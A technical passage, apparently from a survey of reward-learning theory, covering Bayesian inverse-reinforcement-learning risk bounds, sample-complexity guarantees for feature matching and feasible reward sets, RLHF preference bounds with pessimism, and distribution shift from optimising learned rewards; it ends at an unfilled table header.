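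Neither percentage covers an error in the prior, the likelihood or the model of the dynamics. The algorithm uses the dynamics to compute the likelihood, the best achievable value and the evaluation policy's value. The influence of the prior is easiest to see for a policy that the demonstrations give little information about. Suppose the designers know everything except the penalty for entering the lounge, and their prior is uniform from 0 to 10. A nurse with c = 1 takes the hall three times. For a robot that always takes the lounge, the 0.95-VaR is 8.6, compared with a true loss of 3. If the prior runs from 0 to 100 instead, the VaR is 94. The three trips suggest that the penalty is not tiny, but they hardly limit how large it could be, so the upper limit of the prior largely determines the VaR.

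### Tests with perfect demonstrations

Brown and Niekum tested the bound in 200 random worlds, each a grid of 81 cells with one of eight terrain types per cell. A move went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. They drew the true weights at random, computed the optimal policy and used it to generate demonstrations of 100 steps. Since the demonstrations were perfect, they set c to 100.

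For comparison, they used a 2008 bound by Syed and Schapire on how far a policy can fall short when it is learned by matching the demonstrator's visits to each terrain. Both bounds applied to the same kind of learned policy, and the figures are averages over the 200 worlds.

| 95% confidence bound on policy loss | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Worlds in which the bound held |
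|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95-VaR | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 0.99-VaR | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

Brown and Niekum calculate that the Syed and Schapire bound would require 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94, the value the VaR bound gives after one. All three Syed and Schapire figures in the table are vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 10. The absolute weights add up to 1, so the rewards of two cells differ by at most 1, and with γ = 0.9 a difference of 1 at every step adds up to a loss of 10.

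The published figures also do not match the stated settings. With eight features, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the formula in the paper's appendix gives a bound of about 102 for one demonstration, and matching the VaR bound would take about 11,800 demonstrations. The formula gives the published 142.59 for γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.95. Correcting the figures halves the number of demonstrations needed but leaves a gap of four orders of magnitude.

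In the experiment that produced the 98%, the true rewards came from the algorithm's prior, the algorithm had the correct dynamics, and c suited the demonstrator. Under these conditions, a credible bound should hold about as often as promised. The experiment therefore confirms that the computation works, including the sampler's approximations, but it doesn't test the bound when the prior or the likelihood is wrong. In a separate test with a demonstrator who sometimes acted at random, setting c too high often made the bound too low.

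The bound also held for policies that were not learned from the demonstrations. Brown and Niekum replaced the optimal policy's action with a worse one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. With nine demonstrations, the VaR bounds were correct more than 95% of the time.

In a more practical test, Brown and Niekum used a driving simulator to rank three existing policies after a single demonstration of 100 actions. The demonstrator changed lanes at random but never hit a car or left the road. They compared the VaR bound with a worst-case feature bound, which is the largest difference between the discounted time the demonstrator and the policy spend with any one feature, such as being in the left lane. That difference is the loss if the true reward puts all its weight on that feature.

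| Policy | Collisions | 0.95-VaR bound | Worst-case feature bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road but ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road and tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The VaR bound ranked the policies correctly, but the worst-case bound ranked the safe policy last, below the one that steers toward cars. The safe policy keeps to the right lane, so it spends its time very differently from the demonstrator, who wanders between lanes, whereas even a reckless driver spends few steps in a collision. The worst-case bound has to cover a reward that depends only on being in the right lane. The posterior behind the VaR bound gives such a reward little weight, because that reward poorly explains a driver who kept leaving the lane.

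This is also the main reason the VaR bound is so much tighter than Syed and Schapire's. Their bound uses a whole trajectory as one noisy measurement of where the demonstrator tends to go, and it must hold for every possible weighting of the features. The Bayesian method instead treats each of the 100 actions as a choice over known alternatives. At c = 100, a demonstrated action has a probability of less than 1% under any reward that makes an alternative better by only 0.05. A few such choices eliminate most of the candidate rewards, and the bound then excludes the worst 5% of what is left.

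The drawback is that the VaR bound depends on the prior and on an exact model of the demonstrator's errors. Syed and Schapire's guarantee needs neither. It compares the learned policy with the demonstrator's performance, so it holds even for an incompetent demonstrator, although matching one may not be worth much. The VaR bound compares the learned policy with the best possible one, which requires knowing how the demonstrator's actions relate to the best actions.

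### Deciding when to stop

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the bound to decide when a robot has enough demonstrations. After each demonstration, the robot updates its posterior and its policy and recomputes the 0.95-VaR bound. It stops requesting demonstrations once the bound falls below a threshold the user chose.

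A threshold in units of reward would mean little to most users, so they divide the policy loss by the loss of a policy that acts at random. In the hospital, a policy that chooses a route at random has a value of 6.5 and a loss of 1.5. A robot that takes the lounge on one trip in four has a loss of 0.75, so its normalised loss is 0.5. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change the normalised loss.

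Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first success would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound, for the same reason that testing many thresholds on one log does. A posterior probability depends only on the data, so if the model is right, the stopping rule does not affect it. But each additional check makes it more likely that sampling error will produce a bound that is too low.

Trinh and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 in two discrete environments (a grid and a driving task) and two continuous ones (landing a spacecraft and steering around lava). They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 when the robot never stops too early or too late. The score was close to 1 in the discrete tasks. Holding back some demonstrations to test the policy required at least a quarter more demonstrations. Stopping when the policy no longer changed required fewer in the discrete tasks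 but was much less accurate, since a policy can stay the same simply because successive demonstrations repeat information. On a set of grid worlds, the older guarantees would have required between 1.6 and 3.7 million demonstrations for a threshold of 0.1.

They also ran a study with 11 people, who demonstrated actions one at a time through a web interface. With a threshold of 0.3, the robot stopped after participants had demonstrated actions in 22% of the states on the grid and 25% in the driving task. The alternatives needed between 45% and 69%. Participants rated the resulting policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Between 8% and 14% of the actions they demonstrated were suboptimal.

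A robot can need even fewer demonstrations if it chooses the states where it requests them. When Trinh and colleagues' robot requested a demonstration at the state with the highest VaR, it needed about 13% fewer states. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the query expected to reveal most about where the current policy makes serious mistakes. The robot stops when the posterior probability of a loss of ε or more is at most δ. This is a VaR condition, despite the "PAC" in the title, because the probability is over rewards in the posterior.

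They prove an upper limit on the expected number of queries, which they describe as the first such guarantee for active learning from imperfect demonstrators. The proof assumes that the learner knows β and the dynamics. For 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is about 1.5 trillion queries. In their experiments on a 100-cell grid with two starting points, a variant of the method met the same standard of ε and δ within 50 queries and beat querying by VaR. On a smaller grid where the robot could start anywhere, the two approaches performed about equally well.

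### Optimising against the posterior

Designers can also use the bound to improve a policy. Brown and Niekum started with the best policy under the most likely reward and repeatedly changed its action in the one state where a change lowered the 0.99-VaR most. In their example, one demonstration had shown that red cells were worse than white ones but not by how much. The original policy crossed some red cells, and the improved one went around them. But the confidence level 1 − δ applies only to a policy chosen before the rewards are sampled, so a policy tuned on one set of samples needs a fresh set for its final bound.

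VaR has a drawback as a target, because it ignores the size of the losses beyond it. After the nurse's three hall trips, the tolerant reward had a posterior probability of 2.2%, so the 0.95-VaR of always taking the hall was 0. It would still be 0 if the loss under the tolerant reward were a million. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst 5% of cases, which here is 0.022 × 1/0.05 = 0.44, and it grows in proportion to that loss. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) trains a policy to maximise

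λ × (average value) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR of the value),

where both terms are taken over the reward posterior, CVaR now averages the lowest values, and the user picks λ between 0 and 1 according to how cautious the policy should be. With a finite number of states and known dynamics, a linear program finds the optimum. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and unknown dynamics.

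### Problems too large to solve repeatedly

Ordinary Bayesian IRL has to solve the task again for every proposed reward, which is impractical when solving it even once takes hours. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that avoids this by learning from rankings of demonstrations. The Bradley–Terry likelihood depends only on the returns of the two trajectories in each comparison, so computing it doesn't require an optimal policy. The method first trains a neural network to describe each video frame by 64 features, then freezes the network and infers only the reward's weights on those features. With 12 ranked demonstrations of an Atari game, which give 66 pairs, a laptop drew 100,000 rewards from the posterior in about five minutes. Drawing a single sample by the ordinary method took more than ten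 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

With the shortcut, the bound applies to the policy's value instead of its loss. Calculating the loss requires the best achievable value under each sampled reward, which would bring back the heavy computation that the shortcut avoids. Brown and colleagues instead report the 5th percentile of the policy's value across the sampled rewards. This number depends on the scale of the weights, but it can be used to compare policies.

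One test in the game Beam Rider used a policy that does nothing and survives until the emulator stops after 99,994 steps. Its real score was 0, but its average value under the posterior was 102.5, higher than the 57.6 of the best trained policy in the comparison. Its 5th percentile exposed it, at −1,557 compared with 31.5 for the trained policy, because a small uncertainty about the reward per step becomes a large one over 100,000 steps.

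The same check failed in Breakout. The do-nothing policy had a 5th percentile of 1.0, better than the 0.5 of a weak policy that scored some points. The best policy, with a real score of 401, had a 5th percentile of −370. No demonstration had scored more than 32, so the demonstrations contained almost no evidence about play at the best policy's level. After the researchers added one ranked example each from the do-nothing policy and the best policy, their 5th percentiles became −13.5 and 289.

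Another approach keeps demonstrations but works backwards from action values. Finding Q* from a reward means solving the task, whereas finding the reward from Q* takes a single subtraction:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)].

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) fits a Gaussian distribution over Q* and derives the distribution over rewards from it. On 100 small grids, its 90% credible intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 89% for MCMC. For an earlier fast method by Chan and van der Schaar, the figure was 52%, because that method allows for just one Q-function and so understates the uncertainty.

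The new method is less accurate in the tail, which VaR and CVaR depend on. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal one 100, its cautious policies averaged 50 in the worst 10% of cases, compared with 62 for those based on MCMC. It also learned two Atari games from raw pixels, where MCMC is too slow to provide a reference posterior. The simulated demonstrators on the small grids followed the assumed model exactly, as in the earlier grid experiments.

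Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply Bayesian IRL to language models in *The Alignment Auditor*. They trained models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward, and then tried to recover this reward by comparing the models' outputs before and after this training. The inferred reward is linear in frozen features of the text, and they updated its posterior in five rounds of data. They treat the posterior's steady narrowing as evidence that the ambiguity about the reward is shrinking. In this Bayesian model, however, a new comparison can only reduce the fitted variances, even if it contradicts earlier ones, so the posterior would narrow whether or not the model was right.

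Training a language model on the inferred reward was a better test. When trained on the average reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing repetitive or broken-off text. Training on the averages from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the classifier itself. Bou and colleagues use the posterior to flag unfamiliar inputs and doubtful scores, but do not compute a bound on policy loss.

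## How much data reward learning needs

Unlike a Bayesian bound, a PAC guarantee needs no prior. With enough samples, the error stays below ε with probability 1 − δ, whichever reward in the assumed class is the true one. Steier observes that nearly all the required sample sizes are products of the same factors: how well the data cover the task, how complex the task is, a power of the number of steps, 1/ε² and ln(1/δ). Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence therefore takes about 2.3 times as much data, while halving the error takes four times as much.

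The results differ mainly in what ε measures. It can be a gap in value between the robot and the demonstrator, an error in a set of candidate rewards, or a loss compared with the best policy.

### Matching the demonstrator

Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. For the tray robot, the features are entering the lounge, entering the hall, delivering an upright tray and delivering a spilled one. Their weights w are −4, −1, 11 and 1. A policy's expected features μ(π) are the average discounted total of each feature over a trip, and its value is w·μ(π). A nurse who takes the hall on 80% of trips has expected features of 0.2, 0.8, 0.81 and 0.09, which gives a value of 7.4.

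Let π_E be the demonstrator's policy and π the robot's. Then

V(π_E) − V(π) = w·(μ(π_E) − μ(π)) ≤ (|w₁| + … + |w_k|) × (largest difference in any expected feature).

The absolute weights add up to 17, so if the robot matches each of the nurse's expected features to within 0.05, its value is at most 0.85 lower than the nurse's. The designers can use this bound without knowing the individual weights, because it holds for every reward whose absolute weights add up to at most 17. They only need to know that the true reward is within that limit.

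The designers do have to estimate the nurse's expected features from recorded trips. Each total lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, all k feature averages over n trips are within √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)) of their true values with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 trips, four features and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.05. The designers then choose the policy whose expected features are closest to the averages. The nurse's own policy is one of the candidates, and its expected features are within 0.05 of the averages, so the chosen policy's are too. The chosen policy's expected features are therefore within 0.1 of the nurse's, and its value is at most 1.7 below the nurse's.

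Increasing the number of features from four to a million, with the same limit on the weights, would less than double the margin. The number of states doesn't appear in the bound, but the designers need to know the dynamics, or have a simulator, to work out the expected features of each policy they consider.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) introduced an algorithm that learns from a demonstrator in rounds. Each round finds the reward under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin, then computes the best policy for that reward. The algorithm stops when the margin is small. Abbeel and Ng prove that this takes a small number of rounds and yields a policy that performs almost as well as the demonstrator under the true reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

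Like Syed and Schapire's bound, this one doesn't require the nurse to be good at the job. If the nurse always takes the lounge, more data bring the robot's value closer to the lounge's 5, not the hall's 8. The robot's policy loss is the nurse's loss plus the gap between their values, so the designers need to assume a near-optimal nurse only if they want to conclude that the robot's loss is small.

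Syed and Schapire's version of the method can do better than the demonstrator. If the designers know which features are good or bad, a policy that collects more of the good and fewer of the bad than the demonstrator is better under every set of weights consistent with that knowledge. The algorithm searches for such a policy.

A simpler alternative is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to copy the demonstrator's action in each state and ignores the dynamics. One small mistake can take the robot to a state that no demonstration covers, where it makes larger mistakes. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) cites a result that, in the worst case, these errors grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the true reward is in the assumed class, feature matching avoids this growth because it compares feature totals over whole trips.

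### Estimating the feasible reward set

Matching produces a policy but gives little information about the reward. Designers who want to reuse the reward in another building or to understand what the nurse cares about need a different guarantee. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues proposed estimating the whole set of feasible rewards instead of picking one.

Suppose the nurse always takes the hall, and the designers know the whole reward except the penalty c for entering the lounge. If a fraction p of trays spill on the lounge route, that route is worth 9.9 − 9p − c. The hall is worth 8, so the nurse's choice is optimal whenever c ≥ 1.9 − 9p. At the true spill rate of 10%, the feasible set consists of all penalties of at least 1.

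The set depends on the dynamics of a route the nurse never takes. In the most convenient setting, the learner has a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner asks about. For S states, A actions and H steps, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli showed in 2023 that the number of samples needed in the worst case is of order

H³SA(S + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

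and that a simple uniform sampling strategy achieves this up to logarithmic factors. Finding a good policy for one known reward takes roughly a factor of S less. The extra samples pay for an estimate of the dynamics that is accurate enough for every possible reward.

With a fixed dataset, the learner may never find out what the other actions do. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, prove that in this case no algorithm can learn the feasible set, however much data it has. They replace it with two sets that can be learned. If nobody has recorded a trip through the lounge, p could be anything from 0 to 1. Penalties of at least 1.9 are feasible for every possible p and form the inner set. Penalties above −7.1, which include bonuses below 7.1, are feasible for at least one p and form the outer set. The true feasible set lies between the two, and more recordings of the hall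 will not bring them closer together.

Their algorithms use demonstrations together with a log from a behaviour policy that also tries other actions. The simpler one, IRLO, estimates the dynamics from the log and computes both sets as if the estimates were exact. If 13 of 100 lounge trips in the log have a spill, IRLO accepts any penalty of at least 0.73. But at a penalty of 0.8, the lounge's true value is 8.2, so the nurse's choice would not be optimal.

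The other algorithm, PIRLO, allows for this error. It accepts a reward only if the demonstrator is optimal under all dynamics within a confidence region around the estimate, and rejects it only if the demonstrator is optimal under none of them. For 13 spills in 100 trips, a 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 21%. With that interval, PIRLO accepts penalties of at least 1.27, rejects those below 0.01 and leaves the rest undecided, including the true boundary of 1.

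With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated inner set contains only feasible rewards and the estimated outer set contains all of them. Lazzati and colleagues call this property inclusion monotonicity. An algorithm could satisfy it trivially by returning an empty inner set and an outer set of all rewards, so they also prove that both estimates approach the right sets as the data grow. The property means that every reward in the estimated inner set makes the demonstrator exactly optimal, even while the estimates are still rough. Designers can therefore use PIRLO to check a reward produced by another algorithm.

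The number of demonstrations needed does not depend on ε, because the theorems assume a deterministic demonstrator, so a single visit to a state shows which action the demonstrator takes there. If the rarest state on the demonstrator's route appears on 1% of trips, 299 trips include it with 95% probability. For IRLO, the size of the log must grow as H³Z/ε², where Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the log can contain. PIRLO adds a term of order H⁶/(ρε²), where ρ is the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy reproduces one of the demonstrator's state-action pairs at a given step. With H = 20 steps, 100 states, four actions, a log that can reach every combination and ρ = 1%, the added term is 100 times the first.

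Even unlimited demonstrations are not enough on their own. They cannot rule out that an action the demonstrator never takes leads to exactly the same place as the demonstrated one. If it did, and its immediate reward were higher, it would be the better choice. Lazzati and colleagues prove that a reward is therefore certain to be feasible only if it gives the demonstrated action at least as much immediate reward as every alternative. This excludes the shaped reward for the tray robot, which gives more for entering the lounge even though the hall is the best route under it. The rewards that remain do little more than favour whatever the demonstrator did, so the method is close to behavioural cloning.

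None of these theorems requires a good demonstrator either. The demonstrator's policy defines the set, and the algorithms estimate the set correctly even if that policy is poor. But the true reward belongs to the set only if the demonstrator is optimal.

### Large state spaces

All of these sample sizes grow with the number of states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a common remedy is to assume a linear MDP, in which the rewards and dynamics are linear in d known features, so that the bounds depend on d instead of the number of states. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that even under this assumption, the number of demonstrator samples needed to learn the feasible set has to grow in proportion to the number of states. This holds even if the learner can ask for the demonstrator's action in any state, because the features constrain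 the rewards and dynamics but do not determine what the demonstrator does in a state the learner has not asked about.

They therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a score, J*(r) − J(π_E; r), the loss of the demonstrator's policy under a candidate reward r. Their example is a person who slightly prefers a muffin (1) to a cake (0.99), hates vegetable soup (−1) and always eats the muffin. A candidate reward that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake is not feasible but is nearly right, and it scores 0.01. A candidate that gives the soup 1 and the other two −1 scores 2.

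Like the feasible set, the score can miss errors about the cake and the soup, because someone who always eats the muffin reveals nothing about how those two compare. A candidate with 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also scores 0.01, although it is badly wrong about the soup.

The score is much easier to estimate than the feasible set, for the same reason that feature matching needs little data. The demonstrator's value under a linear reward depends only on expected features, so the learner doesn't have to know the demonstrator's action in every state. The CATY-IRL algorithm estimates this value from demonstrations and estimates the best achievable value by exploring the environment. In a linear MDP, it needs on the order of H³d ln(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations and H⁵d(d + ln(1/δ))/ε² exploratory episodes to estimate the score of every linear reward to within ε.

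Without linear structure, reward learning needs on the order of H³SA ln(1/δ)/ε² episodes of exploration for a single candidate reward and H³SA(S + ln(1/δ))/ε² for all candidate rewards at once. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on these rates by more than constant and logarithmic factors. With S = 100 states, A = 4 actions, H = 20 steps, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the two expressions give about 38 million and 1.3 billion episodes. These figures only indicate scale because the constants are missing, but they are large for a task the size of a 10-by-10 grid.

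### Fitting one reward

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study a method that returns a single reward, under a model close to Boltzmann rationality. They assume the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, which makes the best policy under each reward unique. They also assume that the learner knows the dynamics and that the reward is linear in d features. The method picks the feature weights that make the demonstrations look least suboptimal. This is a convex problem, so every local minimum is global.

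Under their main theorem, the squared error in the weights is of order 1/n with n demonstrations, compared with 1/√n in earlier results for this kind of problem. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the demonstrator's trajectories differ from the learned policy's, is also of order 1/n. If the dynamics are deterministic and the model of the demonstrator is right, the squared error is proportional to d/n, and a matching lower bound shows that no estimator can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. With random dynamics, the error can be larger because chance events, such as a spilled tray, also affect the recorded feature totals.

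The theorem applies only above a minimum number of demonstrations. Its error measure gives more weight to directions that change behaviour more, and the result covers only directions that change behaviour at least a little. The theorem also allows the model of the demonstrator to be wrong, but the target is then the best-fitting reward in the class, and the KL divergence falls only to a level set by how badly that reward fits.

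The faster rate does not carry over to the policy's value in general. Four times as many demonstrations reduce the squared error to a quarter but only halve the error itself. Similarly, the value gap implied by a small KL divergence scales with the square root of that divergence, so it usually shrinks as 1/√n. Feature matching achieves the same rate without a model of the demonstrator.

### Learning from comparisons

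The third kind of guarantee concerns rewards learned from pairwise judgements. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume the reward is θ·φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) contains d known features of the prompt s and the response a. The Bradley–Terry probability of preferring one response to another is then σ(θ·x), where x is the first response's features minus the second's. The maximum-likelihood estimate of θ makes the recorded preferences most probable, so it maximises the sum of ln σ(θ·xᵢ), where xᵢ is the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's in comparison i.

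They prove that, apart from a small regularisation term, this estimate satisfies

√(average of (estimated gap − true gap)²) ≤ C√((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

with probability 1 − δ. Each gap is the difference in reward between the two options in a comparison, the average runs over the n comparisons in the data, and C is a constant. The factor γ is the variance of a single answer when the two options are as far apart as the class allows. If the largest possible gap is 3, the better option wins 95.3% of the time and γ is 0.953 × 0.047 = 0.045. If it is 10, γ is about 0.000045, and the bound requires about a million times as many comparisons. When one option nearly always wins, each answer carries very little information about the size of the gap.

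The estimate is therefore accurate on average over the pairs people compared. But it can be very wrong about a pair they rarely compared, and a policy trained on the reward may choose an option from that pair.

Suppose the hospital has a third route, a basement tunnel worth 7, compared with 8 for the hall and 5 for the lounge. The nurse compares the hall with the lounge 999 times, and the tunnel with the hall once. The estimated gap between hall and lounge will be close to 3. But the nurse has a 27% chance, σ(−1), of preferring the tunnel in its only comparison. If so, the likelihood keeps rising as the tunnel's estimated reward rises, so the estimate goes as high as the allowed range permits. If the largest gap allowed is 10, the tunnel's estimated reward is 10 above the hall's, when it is really 1 below. This error of 11 adds only 121/1,000, about 0.12, to the average squared error, so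 the guarantee above can still hold.

A greedy policy, which takes the option with the highest learned reward, now uses the tunnel and has a loss of 1. The expected loss is about 0.27, and more comparisons between the hall and the lounge do not reduce it.

Zhu and colleagues prove the general point with a four-option example in which the greedy policy's expected loss stays above 0.1 however many comparisons there are. They state the theorem for any number of comparisons above 1, but their proof covers only numbers above 500. In the example, nobody compares the best option with any other. Its reward can still be worked out, because it differs from one of the other options by the same feature that separates the two most frequently compared ones. The data need to cover the relevant differences in features, which is a weaker requirement than comparing every option.

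### Why pessimism helps

The remedy, called pessimism, is to rank options by a lower bound on their reward instead of by the estimate. The learner takes all the reward functions consistent with the data at confidence 1 − δ, finds each policy's lowest value under them, and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so these values must be measured relative to a reference option.

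If the lounge's reward is set to 0, the 999 comparisons give the hall a lower bound of about 2.7. The tunnel's one win is weak evidence, because at the 95% level it is consistent with the tunnel's reward being 2.94 below the hall's (σ(−2.94) is 0.05). The tunnel's lower bound is therefore only about 0, so the robot takes the hall.

The proof that this works in general is short. Let π* be the best policy, π̂ the pessimistic choice, V the true value and L the lower bound, both relative to the reference. If the true reward is among the consistent ones, then

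V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − L(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − L(π*).

The first step holds because π̂ is worth at least its lower bound, and the second because π̂ has the highest lower bound. The remaining term is the uncertainty about π* alone. Errors about other options no longer matter, since an overrated option with little data has a low L.

The data therefore only need to cover one good policy, a condition called single-policy coverage. A greedy policy is safe only if the data cover everything it might choose. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's loss is at most the error bound above times a coverage coefficient, up to a constant. In the hospital example, with the lounge as reference, the coefficient is about 1 for the hall and 32 for the tunnel. With 4,000 comparisons, still including only one of the tunnel, the tunnel's coefficient would rise to 63, which cancels the benefit of the larger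 sample.

Pessimism can also make the robot miss a better route. If the tunnel were really worth 10, the robot would still take the hall and lose 2, and the theorem would give no useful bound on that loss. The theorem also holds when the robot is compared with any other policy instead of the best one, so the robot is still guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best route that the data cover. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same dependence on coverage, d and n, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

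To train language models, people often rank several responses at once, and developers split each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimate from these pairs still converges, though maximizing the likelihood of the full ranking gives a more precise estimate in large samples. They also extend the results to comparisons of whole trajectories, where x is the difference between the two trajectories' total features.

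A more serious difficulty is that the theory assumes fixed features. When the reward is not linear in its parameters, as when developers train the whole network, Zhu and colleagues' error bound contains a term that does not vanish as the data grow, and they leave open whether it can be removed. Searching over all rewards consistent with the data is also impractical for a neural network. Developers instead penalise a policy for moving away from the original model, which keeps it near the data. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a rationale for such penalties, and later work replaces the usual penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence to obtain a coverage guarantee. All of this assumes that some reward explains the preferences, which is impossible if, for instance, people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

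The table lists the main guarantees, with n for the number of samples of the relevant kind.

| Guarantee | Benchmark | Main assumptions | Dependence on sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | The demonstrator's value | Reward linear in known features; known dynamics | Value gap shrinks as 1/√n |
| Feasible set from a fixed dataset (IRLO, PIRLO) | The tightest learnable sets inside and outside the feasible set | Finite number of states; deterministic demonstrator; log includes the demonstrator's actions. The true reward is in the feasible set only if the demonstrator is optimal | Error shrinks as 1/√n in the size of the log; the number of demonstrations does not depend on ε |
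| Compatibility score (CATY-IRL) | The demonstrator's loss under each candidate reward | Learner can explore; linear MDP if there are many states | Error shrinks as 1/√n in both demonstrations and exploration |
| Single fitted reward | The best-fitting reward in the class | Linear reward; known dynamics; every feature direction affects behaviour; n above a minimum | Squared error in the weights shrinks as 1/n |
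| Maximum-likelihood reward from comparisons | True reward gaps, averaged over the compared pairs | Bradley–Terry model; linear reward of limited size | Error shrinks as 1/√n |
| Pessimistic policy from comparisons | The best policy, or any other that the data cover | As in the row above, plus coverage of the benchmark policy | Loss shrinks as 1/√n, multiplied by the coverage coefficient |

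## Distribution shift caused by optimising the learned reward

Designers fit a reward to people's judgements of one policy's outputs, then use that reward to train another policy. Training favours outputs that the learned reward scores too highly, so the new policy often produces outputs that were rare in the original data. A small average error on that data may therefore not imply a small error on the new policy's outputs.

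### The change-of-measure inequality

Let e be the learned reward minus the true reward for a given output, which can be a tray robot's whole trip or a language model's response to a prompt. Let P be the distribution of outputs in the reward's training data and Q the distribution of outputs under the new policy. The value error is the difference between the new policy's values under the two rewards, which is the average of e under Q. Weighting each output by w = Q/P, the importance weight, turns this into an average under P:

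E_Q[e] = E_P[w·e].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this average is at most √E_P[w²] × √E_P[e²]. The second factor is the root-mean-square (RMS) reward error on the training data, written ε here. For the first factor, define the chi-squared divergence χ² as the average of (w − 1)² under P. Since w averages 1 under P, the average of w² is 1 + χ², and therefore

value error ≤ ε√(1 + χ²).

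Suppose the hospital's designers learned their reward from the earlier log, in which 80% of trips went through the lounge, and the new policy again takes the hall on 90% of trips. The weights are the same as before, so the average squared weight is 0.2 × 4.5² + 0.8 × 0.125² = 4.06, and its square root is 2.02. If the learned returns have an RMS error of 0.3 on the log, the value error is at most 0.605. This bound is nearly tight. A reward that is exactly right for lounge trips and 0.67 too high for every hall trip has an RMS error of 0.3 on the log and a value error of 0.60.

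If the new policy can produce an output that has zero probability under P, such as a trip through a tunnel the old policy never used, χ² and the bound are both infinite. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every response some probability, so the bound is finite for any one prompt, but it can still be very large.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, make this inequality one part of a bound for language models. They consider developers who test a policy on n prompts with K responses each and average the learned reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the logarithm of w, where w now compares the new policy's probability for the response with that of a reference policy, usually the model before this training. On average, it equals β times the KL divergence between the two policies. Because the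 logarithm can be huge for rare responses, developers often clip it to lie between −τ and τ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap between the measured average and the true objective is at most the sum of three terms:

- Sampling error: (1 + 2βτ)(√(ln(4/δ)/2n) + √(ln(4/δ)/2nK)), with probability 1 − δ.
- Reward-shift error: ε√(1 + χ²).
- Clipping error: β times the average amount by which clipping changes the logarithm.

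With β = 0.05, τ = 10, δ = 0.05 and one response to each of 10,000 prompts, the sampling error is at most 0.059. Testing four times as many prompts would halve this bound, but the other two terms do not depend on the number of prompts.

Tang and colleagues also separate a change in the prompts from a change in the policy. They show that √(1 + χ²) is at most a prompt factor times a policy factor, where the policy factor is taken at the worst prompt. Suppose medical questions make up 10% of the prompts in the reward's training data but 40% of those in use. The average squared weight of the prompts is then 0.1 × 4² + 0.9 × (2/3)² = 2, so the prompt factor is 1.41 even if the policy hasn't changed, and keeping the policy close to the reference doesn't reduce it.

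The bound also requires ε, which cannot be determined from comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding 0.3 to the score of every response to medical questions would change ε without changing any predicted preference.

The designers can avoid part of this problem by bounding the new policy's improvement over the old one instead of the new policy's value. If the prompts stay the same, the error in the estimated improvement is the average of (w − 1)e, so adding a constant to e doesn't change it. This error is at most √χ² times the standard deviation of e. But the designers still need to know how large the remaining errors are on the true reward's scale, and they can learn that from comparisons only by assuming a model of the noise.

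### Best-of-N selection

The shift is easy to calculate for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest learned reward. Let u be the fraction of the model's possible answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1 (assuming no ties). The winner falls below a given u only if all N answers do, which has probability uᴺ, so the winner's density is Nuᴺ⁻¹. This density is the weight w, and the average of its square is

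∫₀¹ N²u²ᴺ⁻² du = N²/(2N − 1),

which is about N/2 when N is large. The table gives the resulting bound for an RMS reward error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also gives the KL divergence from the original model, which is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

| N | Average squared weight | KL divergence | Bound on value error |
|---|---|---|---|
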